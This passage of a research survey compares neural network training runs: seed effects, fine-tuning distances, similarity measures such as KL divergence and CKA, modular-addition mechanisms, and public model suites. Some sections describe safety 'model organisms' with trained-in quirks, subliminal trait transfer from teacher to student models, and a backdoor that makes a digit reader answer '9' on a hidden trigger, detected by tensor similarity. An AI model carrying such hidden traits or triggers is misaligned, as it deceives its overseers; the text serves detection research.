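Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with two other training methods. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The other was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which here rewarded correct answers.

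| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Runs farther from the base than any two reruns are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
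| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The first row includes the four reruns and one earlier SFT run. The GRPO models had learned their task, but on this measure they were no farther from the base than from one another. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a change, because a distance of that size could hide a change common to all the runs.

A large gap between the base and the reruns is also weaker evidence than it appears. If fine-tuning had no effect beyond that of rerunning, the base would be like a fifth run alongside the four reruns. Any of the five could be the outlier, so the chance that it is the base can be as high as one in five, however wide the gap. In general, k reruns can't give a p-value below 1/(k+1), so reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were farther from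 the base than from one another.

Rebuilding a graph on another type of GPU changed it about as much as a new seed did, and they withdrew an earlier claim that DPO's effect grew with more steps because the difference was no larger than that variation. They also tested whether the new pairs indicated a new mechanism. Corrupting the layer-14 features that only the fine-tuned graph used changed the output far more than corrupting random ones. But if the mechanism were new, those features should also have mattered more after fine-tuning than before, relative to the features that only the base graph used, and the reverse was true at two of three settings. They conclude that the structure of the activity changed and make no claim about the mechanism.

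### The same behaviour, trained in seven ways

So far D_2 and R_2 have stayed fixed. Safety researchers often vary them unintentionally when they build "model organisms", which are models trained to have an odd behaviour so that others can test whether interpretability tools find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. The behaviours were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

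They used seven methods to train each behaviour. Six were SFT on example conversations, SFT on documents that mention the behaviour indirectly, and DPO, each with and without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh added the behaviour to the preference data from OLMo's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise by accident. They then adjusted the amount of training until the models trained on the same behaviour showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points.

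The versions still differed widely in how easily four interpretability tools exposed the behaviour. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The seventh method usually gave some of the least readable models, but the ranking of the others changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Replacing the training examples for the submarine habit with synthetic ones also made the habit harder to find. By contrast, three different data orders for the cake beliefs gave nearly the same scores. In the notation above, D_2 and R_2 mattered much more than ξ_2. However, the cake beliefs were hard to read under most methods, which left less room for data order to affect the scores.

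Two models that show a behaviour equally often can still differ in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good organism must also keep its base model's general ability and produce natural text and internal activity, and says the Lottery suite reports only how often the behaviour occurs. Some of the spread may therefore come from side effects of training. Either way, "OLMo with a taste for Italian food" describes at least seven models, and a tool that works on one may fail on another.

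### Traits that pass between related models

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 "students", models that learned a behaviour by imitating the answers of one of the others. They always chose a student with a different base from its teacher's, to avoid an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 under the name subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

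1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although no cat appears in its training data. Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, and offered a mathematical reason. Suppose the student has weights θ_0 and the teacher has θ_0 + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the network's outputs change with each weight, measured at θ_0. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves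 the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap of that step with Δ is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves the overlap at zero. If the student starts from other weights, its own J replaces one of the two, the square disappears, and the step may go either way.

The argument covers one training step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that the overlap persists over many steps in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In language models, the "shared initialisation" is a trained base model, so teacher and student share θ_0, D_1 and ξ_1. The cat experiment alone cannot show which of these matters.

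Later studies disagree about whether transfer requires a shared base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. An OLMo student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favored cats named cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skill at counting letters transferred to a student with the teacher's base, while a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as a control's 9.3%. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found some transfer to a Llama student, using a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. A Qwen student trained on the same lists reached 57% to 80%.

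*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) separately varied the starting weights, data order, corpus, size and architecture of the base models. It concludes that teacher and student need not share any of these for a trait to pass between them. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that only networks that start out very similar develop the internal structure needed to pass on a trait. The first paper's direct experiments are stronger evidence than the second's argument. The best reading at present is that a shared base can make the transfer much stronger but is not required.

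The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased, and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. One student named wolves 50% of the time with its standard system prompt and 13% without it. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer without LoRA.

### Testing for a common starting point

Better evidence that θ_0 leaves its own mark comes from tests of whether two released models descend from one set of starting weights. Zhu and colleagues compare hidden units, of which each transformer layer has thousands. Their places in the file are as arbitrary as the heads' numbers, but training normally leaves each unit in its place. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of another, unit 57 in the first should still resemble unit 57 in the second. The test has four steps:

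1. In each layer, compare the weights of every hidden unit in one model with those of every unit in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
3. Measure how closely this pairing follows the order in the files.
4. Combine the results from all layers into one p-value.

If two models start from independent random parameters, every pairing is equally likely, whatever data they were trained on. A threshold of 1% therefore wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs of models. Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent, including pairs in which one model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

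They also trained two OLMo models on the same data, with different starting weights and data orders, to see whether close similarity would cause a false positive. Across four tests and four checkpoints, one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units without changing its output. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which pairs one model's units with the other's twice, using a different weight matrix from the layer each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. This test has no exact guarantee, but it separated the 69 related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones. It also works on parts of models, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were cut down to make Meta's smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

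SeedPrints, a method from another group, looks for traces of θ_0 in a model's outputs. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that untrained transformers already predict some tokens more often than others. Given random text, a GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and seed 42 predicted token 23,062 most often, in up to 6% of trials. With seed 43, it predicted a different token most often.

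In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whether such biases survive training. They feed random inputs to two models, pick the outputs that score lowest in both, and check whether the two models' scores for those outputs rise and fall together across inputs. They trained small models from four seeds on the same text in the same order. At a threshold of 1%, the test linked each trained model to its own untrained version and linked none of the mismatched pairs they report. Only θ_0 differed, so it must be the source of the surviving trace. The trace is very weak, with correlations of about 0.006, and four seeds are too few to estimate an error rate.

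On 58 public models, SeedPrints scored an AUC of 0.992, where AUC is the chance that a related pair ranks above an unrelated one and 1 is perfect. A simpler method that compares the spread of attention weights scored about the same (0.995), but it could not distinguish models by their seeds.

### Why common descent is not sameness

A positive result from these tests shows that two models are related, but it is weak evidence of how similar they are now. CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's next-token predictions differ more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's do, even though the original Llama and Llama 2 were initialized independently.

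Models that share no weights can also be as similar as a model and its fine-tuned descendant. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 factual prompts to 32 models and compared the 20 most likely next tokens for each prompt. They corrected the scores for overlap unrelated to the prompt. Pythia models of different sizes, which share data but no weights, scored 0.35, models and their fine-tuned descendants scored 0.33, and models with no known connection scored 0.17. The first two figures come from three pairs each, but they show why similar outputs are poor evidence of descent.

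Fine-tuning normally leaves heads in their places, as it does hidden units. If Pythia-14M has noun phrase heads at [L4, H1] and [L4, H2], those are therefore the first places to look for them in a fine-tuned version, though not in a run from a new seed. The heads may not still do the same job after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for keeping track of entities, and another in which SFT disrupted circuits of heads more than reinforcement learning did.

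## Choosing a standard of sameness: weights, behaviour, representations or mechanism

Anyone who treats two trained networks as the same model has to say in what respect they match, because a shared origin doesn't make them the same. Researchers use five main standards, listed here roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Standard | What has to match | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Every number in the weight file | All the other standards |
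| Weights equal up to a symmetry | The weights, after a change that cannot affect the output, such as reordering hidden units | The same behaviour on every input |
| Same behaviour | The output for each input | Nothing certain about the inside |
| Same representations up to rotation | How a layer's activity arranges the inputs relative to one another | Nothing certain about the output |
| Same algorithm | The steps from input to answer | Usually the same answers, but not the same confidence in them |

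Two networks behave identically if their weights are the same, or even if their weights differ only by a symmetry. Networks that behave identically can still have different representations or algorithms. Networks can also share a representation and behave differently, because later layers may use it in different ways.

### One function, many sets of weights

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show why weights are a poor guide to what a network does. Let

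f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weight 2. The other has incoming weights 1 and 1 and outgoing weight 3. With the incoming weights first, the weight file reads (1, −1, 1, 1, 2, 3).

Swapping the two units gives (1, 1, 1, −1, 3, 2). The two lists differ in four places, by 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the distance between them is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √10, or about 3.2. The swap leaves the function f unchanged, just as swapping two attention heads leaves a layer's output unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry.

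Averaging the two files gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 2.5, 2.5). Both hidden units then compute ReLU(x₁), so the network computes 5·ReLU(x₁). At the input (1, 1) it returns 5, while f returns 6. The midpoint between two sets of weights that compute the same function can therefore compute a different function, so a loss barrier between two networks doesn't show that they behave differently.

ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the file becomes (10, −10, 1, 1, 0.2, 3). The new file is a distance of about 12.9 from the old one, but the network still computes f. Many transformers replace ReLU with smoother functions that don't have this symmetry. But we can still double an attention head's value weights without changing what the network computes, if we halve the weights that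 carry the head's output onwards.

Two networks can compute the same function even when no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. Suppose the network has a third hidden unit, and two units with the same incoming weights together compute 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Their outgoing weights could be 1 and 2, or 1.5 and 1.5. Both versions compute f, but neither symmetry turns one into the other.

### Behaviour and the inputs that test it

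Nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so researchers compare behaviour on a sample, and the result can depend on which sample they choose. For example, the functions f and 5·ReLU(x₁) agree whenever x₂ is 0, so a test set of only such inputs would show no difference between them.

A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, exploits this gap. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained a network to read house numbers from photographs and then taught it to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on ordinary images did not reveal the change, but their measure, tensor similarity, did, and traced it to the digit 9. Tensor similarity uses only the weights to calculate how well two networks' outputs would agree, on average, over random inputs drawn from a bell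 curve. A score of 1 means the outputs are the same on every input, up to a constant positive factor. Reordering hidden units doesn't affect the score. The method works only on networks that use multiplication where ordinary ones use functions like ReLU, so researchers can't apply it to Pythia or most other existing models.

A comparison of behaviour also depends on which outputs one compares. Equal accuracy can hide different answers, as the experiments with rounding noise showed. For language models, the finest comparison uses the probability that each network gives to every possible next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

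KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log₂[p(s)/q(s)]

Here p and q are the two networks' predictions, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens s. Suppose only "fox" and "dog" can come next. If p gives each of them 50% and q gives them 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits. This is the average number of extra bits per token needed to encode text drawn from p with a code designed for q. The divergence is zero only when the predictions are identical. It isn't symmetric, and exchanging p and q in this example gives about 0.19 bits.

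Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between Pythia runs that differed only in their seeds. They used five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every network gives nearly equal probability to all tokens, and the divergence hardly changes.
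2. From step 16 to 256, the networks quickly become more alike. They learn how common each token is but mostly ignore the context.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they quickly become less alike as they begin to use context, each in its own way.
4. From step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they started.

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the networks were getting better at predicting the text even as they became less alike. The fourth phase began around the time induction heads form.

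High agreement early in training is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. At step 256 the networks agree largely because they have all learned how often each word occurs, which doesn't require linking an adjective to its noun. Agreement also varied widely between words, which the average doesn't show. The networks came to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they finished training less alike than they started. Nouns, verbs and adjectives diverged more than function words did, and these are the words a noun phrase head deals with.

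Fehlauer and colleagues tested only 4,662 tokens. The early phases also overlap with a planned rise in the learning rate, which may have affected their timing. The two later phases also appeared in the MultiBERTs, whose saved checkpoints start too late to show the earlier ones.

To judge whether a divergence between seeds is large, we need to compare it with the divergences that other changes produce. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) put many kinds of change on one scale in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each of 10,000 passages from the Pile, and estimated the KL divergence between models from the differences. Because they scored whole passages, they could compare models that split text into tokens differently, which Fehlauer and colleagues' method can't do.

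| What differs | KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, late in a Pythia run | 0.01–0.05 |
| Seed, Pythia-410M | about 0.1 |
| Size, Pythia-410M to 6.9B | 0.15–1.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Storing the weights in 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Storing the weights in 4 bits | 0.49 (median) |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 (median) |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 (median) |

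On this scale a new seed is a small change. However, Kishino and colleagues dropped two of the nine seeds because their loss spiked during training, so the seed figure covers only runs that went smoothly. The rows also come from different models, as the seed figure is for one size of Pythia and the 8-bit and 4-bit figures are from 50 popular models.

Even so, the 8-bit row shows that storing a model in 8 bits typically changed its predictions about four times as much as a new seed did, although it changes each weight only slightly and leaves every head in its place. A claim about heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 could easily hold after 8-bit storage and fail with a new seed, despite the new seed's smaller effect on predictions.

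Weights can also keep drifting while behaviour barely changes. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000 of the Pythia runs, the squared distance the weights moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The KL divergence grew much more slowly, as the number of steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33. With a power of 0.2, ten times as many steps give only 1.6 times the divergence. Kishino and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to symmetries, which allow many different weight files to produce the same predictions, but they call this analysis preliminary.

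### Representations and their usual measure

A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers that its units produce. Two networks may hold the same information in different coordinates. If one network's activity is a rotated version of the other's, the next layer's weights can undo the rotation and leave the network's output unchanged. A useful comparison of representations should therefore ignore rotations.

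Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this by comparing how two networks relate the inputs to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks, and it has become one of the most widely used measures of its kind, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). The calculation has three steps:

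1. Feed the same n inputs to both networks. Record one layer's activity in each as a table with a row per input and a column per unit, and subtract each column's average. Call the tables X and Y.
2. For each network, multiply every pair of rows together (the dot product). This gives an n-by-n table showing which inputs the layer treats as alike.
3. Treat the two n-by-n tables as long lists of numbers, and take the cosine of the angle between them.

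For the simplest version, linear CKA, this comes to

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either layer, or multiplying all its activity by the same number, leaves the score unchanged, and the layers can have different widths.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that also ignores stretching, which the next layer can undo too, breaks down in wide layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, any measure that ignores every reversible linear change gives the same score to all representations whose rows are linearly independent. Ignoring stretching also discards the relative size of different directions, which is informative because networks trained from different starting weights tend to develop similar large directions. CKA could identify corresponding layers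 in networks trained from different random starts, where older measures failed. It also showed that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that networks trained on different datasets resemble each other in their early layers but not in their later ones.

CKA counts stretches as differences, so it can give a lower score to networks that compute the same function. On the four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the hidden units of the two-unit network output (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), the corners of a square. Swapping the units leaves f unchanged and gives a CKA of exactly 1. Multiplying one unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 also leaves f unchanged, but it turns the square into a long rectangle, and CKA falls to 101/(√2 · √10001), or about 0.71. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicated and redundant units can also change the score.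 A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently.

A high CKA score can also mislead. With far more units than inputs, even random activity scores close to 1, because each network's responses to any two inputs are then about equally different. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, and corrected formulas are available. Similar inputs can also raise the score, because they tend to produce similar activity in almost any network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts for the similarity of the inputs. The adjusted score tracked differences in accuracy on corrupted images better than plain CKA did.

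Neither correction shows how the rest of the network uses a representation. The function g(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has the same hidden activity as f on every input, so their CKA is 1. But at (1, 1), g returns 4 and f returns 6.

### The clock and the pizza

To support a claim about mechanism, researchers need to compare how networks reach their answers. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 numbers, and argued that some of them used a previously undescribed algorithm.

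The algorithm that earlier work had found, which they call the Clock, has three steps:

1. Place each input number on a circle, with a at angle wa and b at angle wb. The step between neighbouring numbers is w = 2πk/59, where the whole number k is the frequency of that circle.
2. Multiply the coordinates of the two points together in the right combinations, which gives the point at angle w(a + b).
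3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza starts from the same circle but never multiplies:

1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, which marks out a slice of the pizza.
3. Use absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute, to work out which line the midpoint is on. The score for c is then |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

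The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a dial of 12, the numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Their sums are 8 and 10, but both midpoints fall on the centre, so the Pizza can't distinguish the two sums. Networks solve this by using several circles with different frequencies, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

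Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. The score of the correct answer should depend on the difference between a and b in a Pizza but not in a Clock. They defined a measure called distance irrelevance, which is near 0 when the difference matters strongly. It was 0.85 for a network with ordinary attention and 0.17 for one whose attention always weighted both numbers equally. For the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores on a single circle, against 75% for the Clock formula. When they gradually changed the attention from one type to the other, the algorithm switched fairly sharply. Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy, so the algorithms could not be told apart by their answers alone.

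Later work has undercut that conclusion. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accepted that the circuits differed but described both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. This procedure resembles a classical way of finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct sum is in all the sets. McCracken and colleagues compared the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

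Seven months later, a team with many of the same members examined 703 trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They separately downloaded the original Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In that network, as in the Pizza, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed a flat disc, the shape that adding two points on a circle produces. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

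This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because it covers hundreds of runs and includes the network originally used as the example of the Clock. The two kinds of attention still gave statistically distinguishable results, and the original scores of 0.17 and 0.85 still need an explanation. But the difference now looks like one of degree within a single mechanism.

Two networks can share a mechanism and still differ in their detailed outputs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports the same wave-like pattern in the weights in every run from random starting weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that when networks differed only in their starting weights, their scores across all possible answers had a correlation of just 0.446. This is probably because each network uses only a few of the available frequencies, and these frequencies differ between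 runs. Networks using different frequencies would agree on the right answer but rank the wrong ones differently.

### Comparing algorithms without knowing them

Researchers can write down the candidate algorithms for modular addition, but they can't do this for most of what a language model does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) therefore proposes a way to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is.

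Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as a description of a network's algorithm at a chosen level of detail. Any network that fits the description is an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They compare whole sets of implementations because one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms, a problem they take from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Comparing two circuits therefore doesn't settle whether their algorithms match.

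Nobody can list every implementation, so their procedure, called Congruity, samples some:

1. In each network, find parts that make no difference to the task.
2. Disturb or remove some of those parts to make variants. Each variant should still have the original interpretation.
3. Run the variants on the same inputs, and measure how accurately a linear formula can convert one variant's internal activity into another's, in both directions.
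4. Check whether a variant of the first network is closer to another variant of that network or to a variant of the second. Repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn.

If q is the share of comparisons in which the variant from the same network is closer, the score is

congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

When the two networks are indistinguishable, q is about one half and congruity is about 1. When variants of the same network are always closer, q is 1 and congruity is 0.

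Sun and Toneva first tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and then check it and two that count to find duplicates. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected broad similarities between algorithms.

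The second test used real language models and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the circuits for this task and reported that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models share another. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M each resembled one of the GPT-2 models more than expected. If the result holds up, a researcher could study this task in Pythia-160M and apply the findings to a Pythia model more than 17 times larger. Neither test compared ordinary training runs that differ only in their seed.

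Whether two networks count as equivalent depends on how much detail the interpretation includes. If it specifies the complete circuit with all its weights, only an exact copy is equivalent. Any network with the same behaviour is equivalent if the interpretation gives only the function from inputs to outputs. In Congruity, the choice of which parts to disturb sets the level of detail, and Sun and Toneva offer no general rule for making that choice.

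They also prove how representations and interpretations constrain each other. In simplified form, one of their results is

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + slack

Here d_interp is the distance between the two interpretations and d_repr is the distance between the networks' representations. Each κ is the largest distance between any two implementations of one interpretation, and the slack covers differences in output and imperfections in the representations. Similar representations guarantee similar interpretations when the interpretations are detailed, because the κ terms are then small, but the guarantee is very weak for very abstract interpretations, whose κ terms are large. A companion result shows that if the interpretations are close, the representations can't be very far apart. Both results assume that the representations are nearly linear. The first also assumes that they preserve the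 parts of the circuit that matter, which a researcher may not be able to check.

### Which standard a claim needs

An auditor who has tested a weight file can use a checksum to check whether a company has deployed the same file, because the standard here is identical weights. Averaging two networks, or copying an edit from one to the other, requires their weights to correspond position by position. One network's units may first have to be reordered to match the other's, since plain averaging can fail even when both networks compute the same function.

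Claims about what a model will output should be tested by comparing behaviour on inputs like those the model will receive in use. A claim that no trigger can set off a harmful answer is much harder to support this way, because the sample may not include the trigger. A claim that two networks arrange words or images similarly inside a layer should be tested by comparing representations, preferably with a corrected form of CKA and a check against untrained networks.

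The claim that Pythia-14M has noun phrase heads is about mechanism. Similar predictions in a second run would be some evidence that that run has them too, but not enough, and a low CKA between the runs wouldn't rule it out. The researcher has to test what the second run's heads do and say how much detail must match. "Two heads in layer 4 link modifiers to nouns" is a stricter description than "attention links modifiers to nouns". A run that used three heads in layer 3 for this would fit only the second description, so the researcher should choose the description before examining the new run.

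## Choosing which runs to compare

When a researcher tests the noun phrase claim on a second network, the choice of network limits what the result can show. Suppose the second network has no such heads. If it differs from the first only in its starting weights, the heads probably depend on those weights or on training noise. If it is also larger and was trained on different text, the researcher can't tell which difference explains their absence.

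Finding the same heads in a network with a different size, dataset and seed is better evidence that they are general than finding them after changing only one of these. But if a finding doesn't hold in the new network, explaining why requires comparing runs that differ in only one way.

### Changing one element at a time

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different result may be due to |
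|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, θ_0, data, order, settings | Noise, such as rounding |
| θ_0 | A, data, order, settings | Starting weights, or noise |
| Order and packing | A, θ_0, source data, settings | Which text the network read when, or noise |
| D | A, θ_0, settings | Content of the data, its order, or noise |
| A | Data, order, settings | Architecture, its new starting weights, or noise |

Every row includes noise because it produced as much variation as new starting weights did in the small networks that Summers and Dinneen trained. The first row is the control for the others. Repeating the original run exactly, apart from uncontrolled noise, shows how much noise alone changes the result. Without that control, a researcher could easily attribute a change to the starting weights when rounding would have caused it anyway.

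*TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects language models, gives an example of the second row. The researchers trained two more copies of the baseline model, which has about a billion parameters, from new starting weights but with the same data order. Scores for robustness to altered text stayed stable across the three runs, so the starting weights are unlikely to explain the differences between tokenizers. Because the data order was fixed, the test did not measure the effect of reshuffling the data.

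Changing the seed does not always change every random part of training. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that read both images and text, reports results from groups of three seeds. The seed set the starting weights but was not passed to the routine that shuffles the data, so all three runs in a group read the same batches in the same order. The paper points this out and calls the reported spread a lower bound. It may be close to the full spread, though, if these models behave like Summers and Dinneen's networks.

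The dataset can also have its own seed, when developers draw a random subset from a larger collection. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) varied that draw while holding the training seed fixed, for models of 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. Scores on a set of benchmarks had a standard deviation of at most 0.56 percentage points, about the same as when the training seed was changed. For random subsets of one educational web collection, the draw affected scores less than the training seed did in the smaller model (0.26 against 0.41 points) and more in the larger one (0.45 against 0.09). Each figure comes from three runs, which is too few to rank the two causes. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from three runs has about a one in five chance of being less than half the true value.

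### The public suites

Few researchers can afford to train language models repeatedly, so most comparisons rely on released suites of models, such as MultiBERTs, an early example. In 2021 a Stanford group led by Siddharth Karamcheti released ten runs of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues trained 1,050 models to test whether small experiments can predict which dataset is best for a larger model. The largest seeded release of 2026 is Delphi, from the open Marin project. According to *Meta Models* (2026), it has 88 runs that share one recipe and differ mainly in scale, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOPs).

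| Suite | What varies | Runs and checkpoints | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | θ_0 and data order together | 25 runs, with 28 intermediate checkpoints for 5 of them | One (BERT-base) |
| Stanford GPT-2 | Seed, size | 10 runs, 600 checkpoints each | 124M and 355M |
| Pythia | Size, and whether the Pile is deduplicated | 16 runs in the main suite, 154 checkpoints each | 70M to 12B |
| PolyPythias | θ_0 and batch composition together | 45 new runs, 154 checkpoints each | 14M to 410M |
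| PolyPythias, separated seeds | Meant to vary θ_0 or data order alone | 6 runs, 154 checkpoints each | 160M |
| DataDecide | Dataset, size, seed | 1,050 runs, over 30,000 checkpoints in all | 4M to 1B |
| Delphi | Scale, seed | 88 runs, including three seeds at each of two large budgets | 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs for the seeded runs |

van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten runs of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design, each on 210 billion tokens, that another group trained in 2024 but did not release.

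Pythia is the natural choice for changing A, because all its sizes read the same batches in the same order. However, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an independent note by the Pythia Paths project (2026), reports that the settings for the two largest models omitted an initialisation value, so comparing them with the smaller models also changes the rule for setting the starting weights. Checkpoint labels also need care, since "step 1000" in the first release of Pythia-410M is the 500th update. EleutherAI doubled the labels to match the amount of text read.

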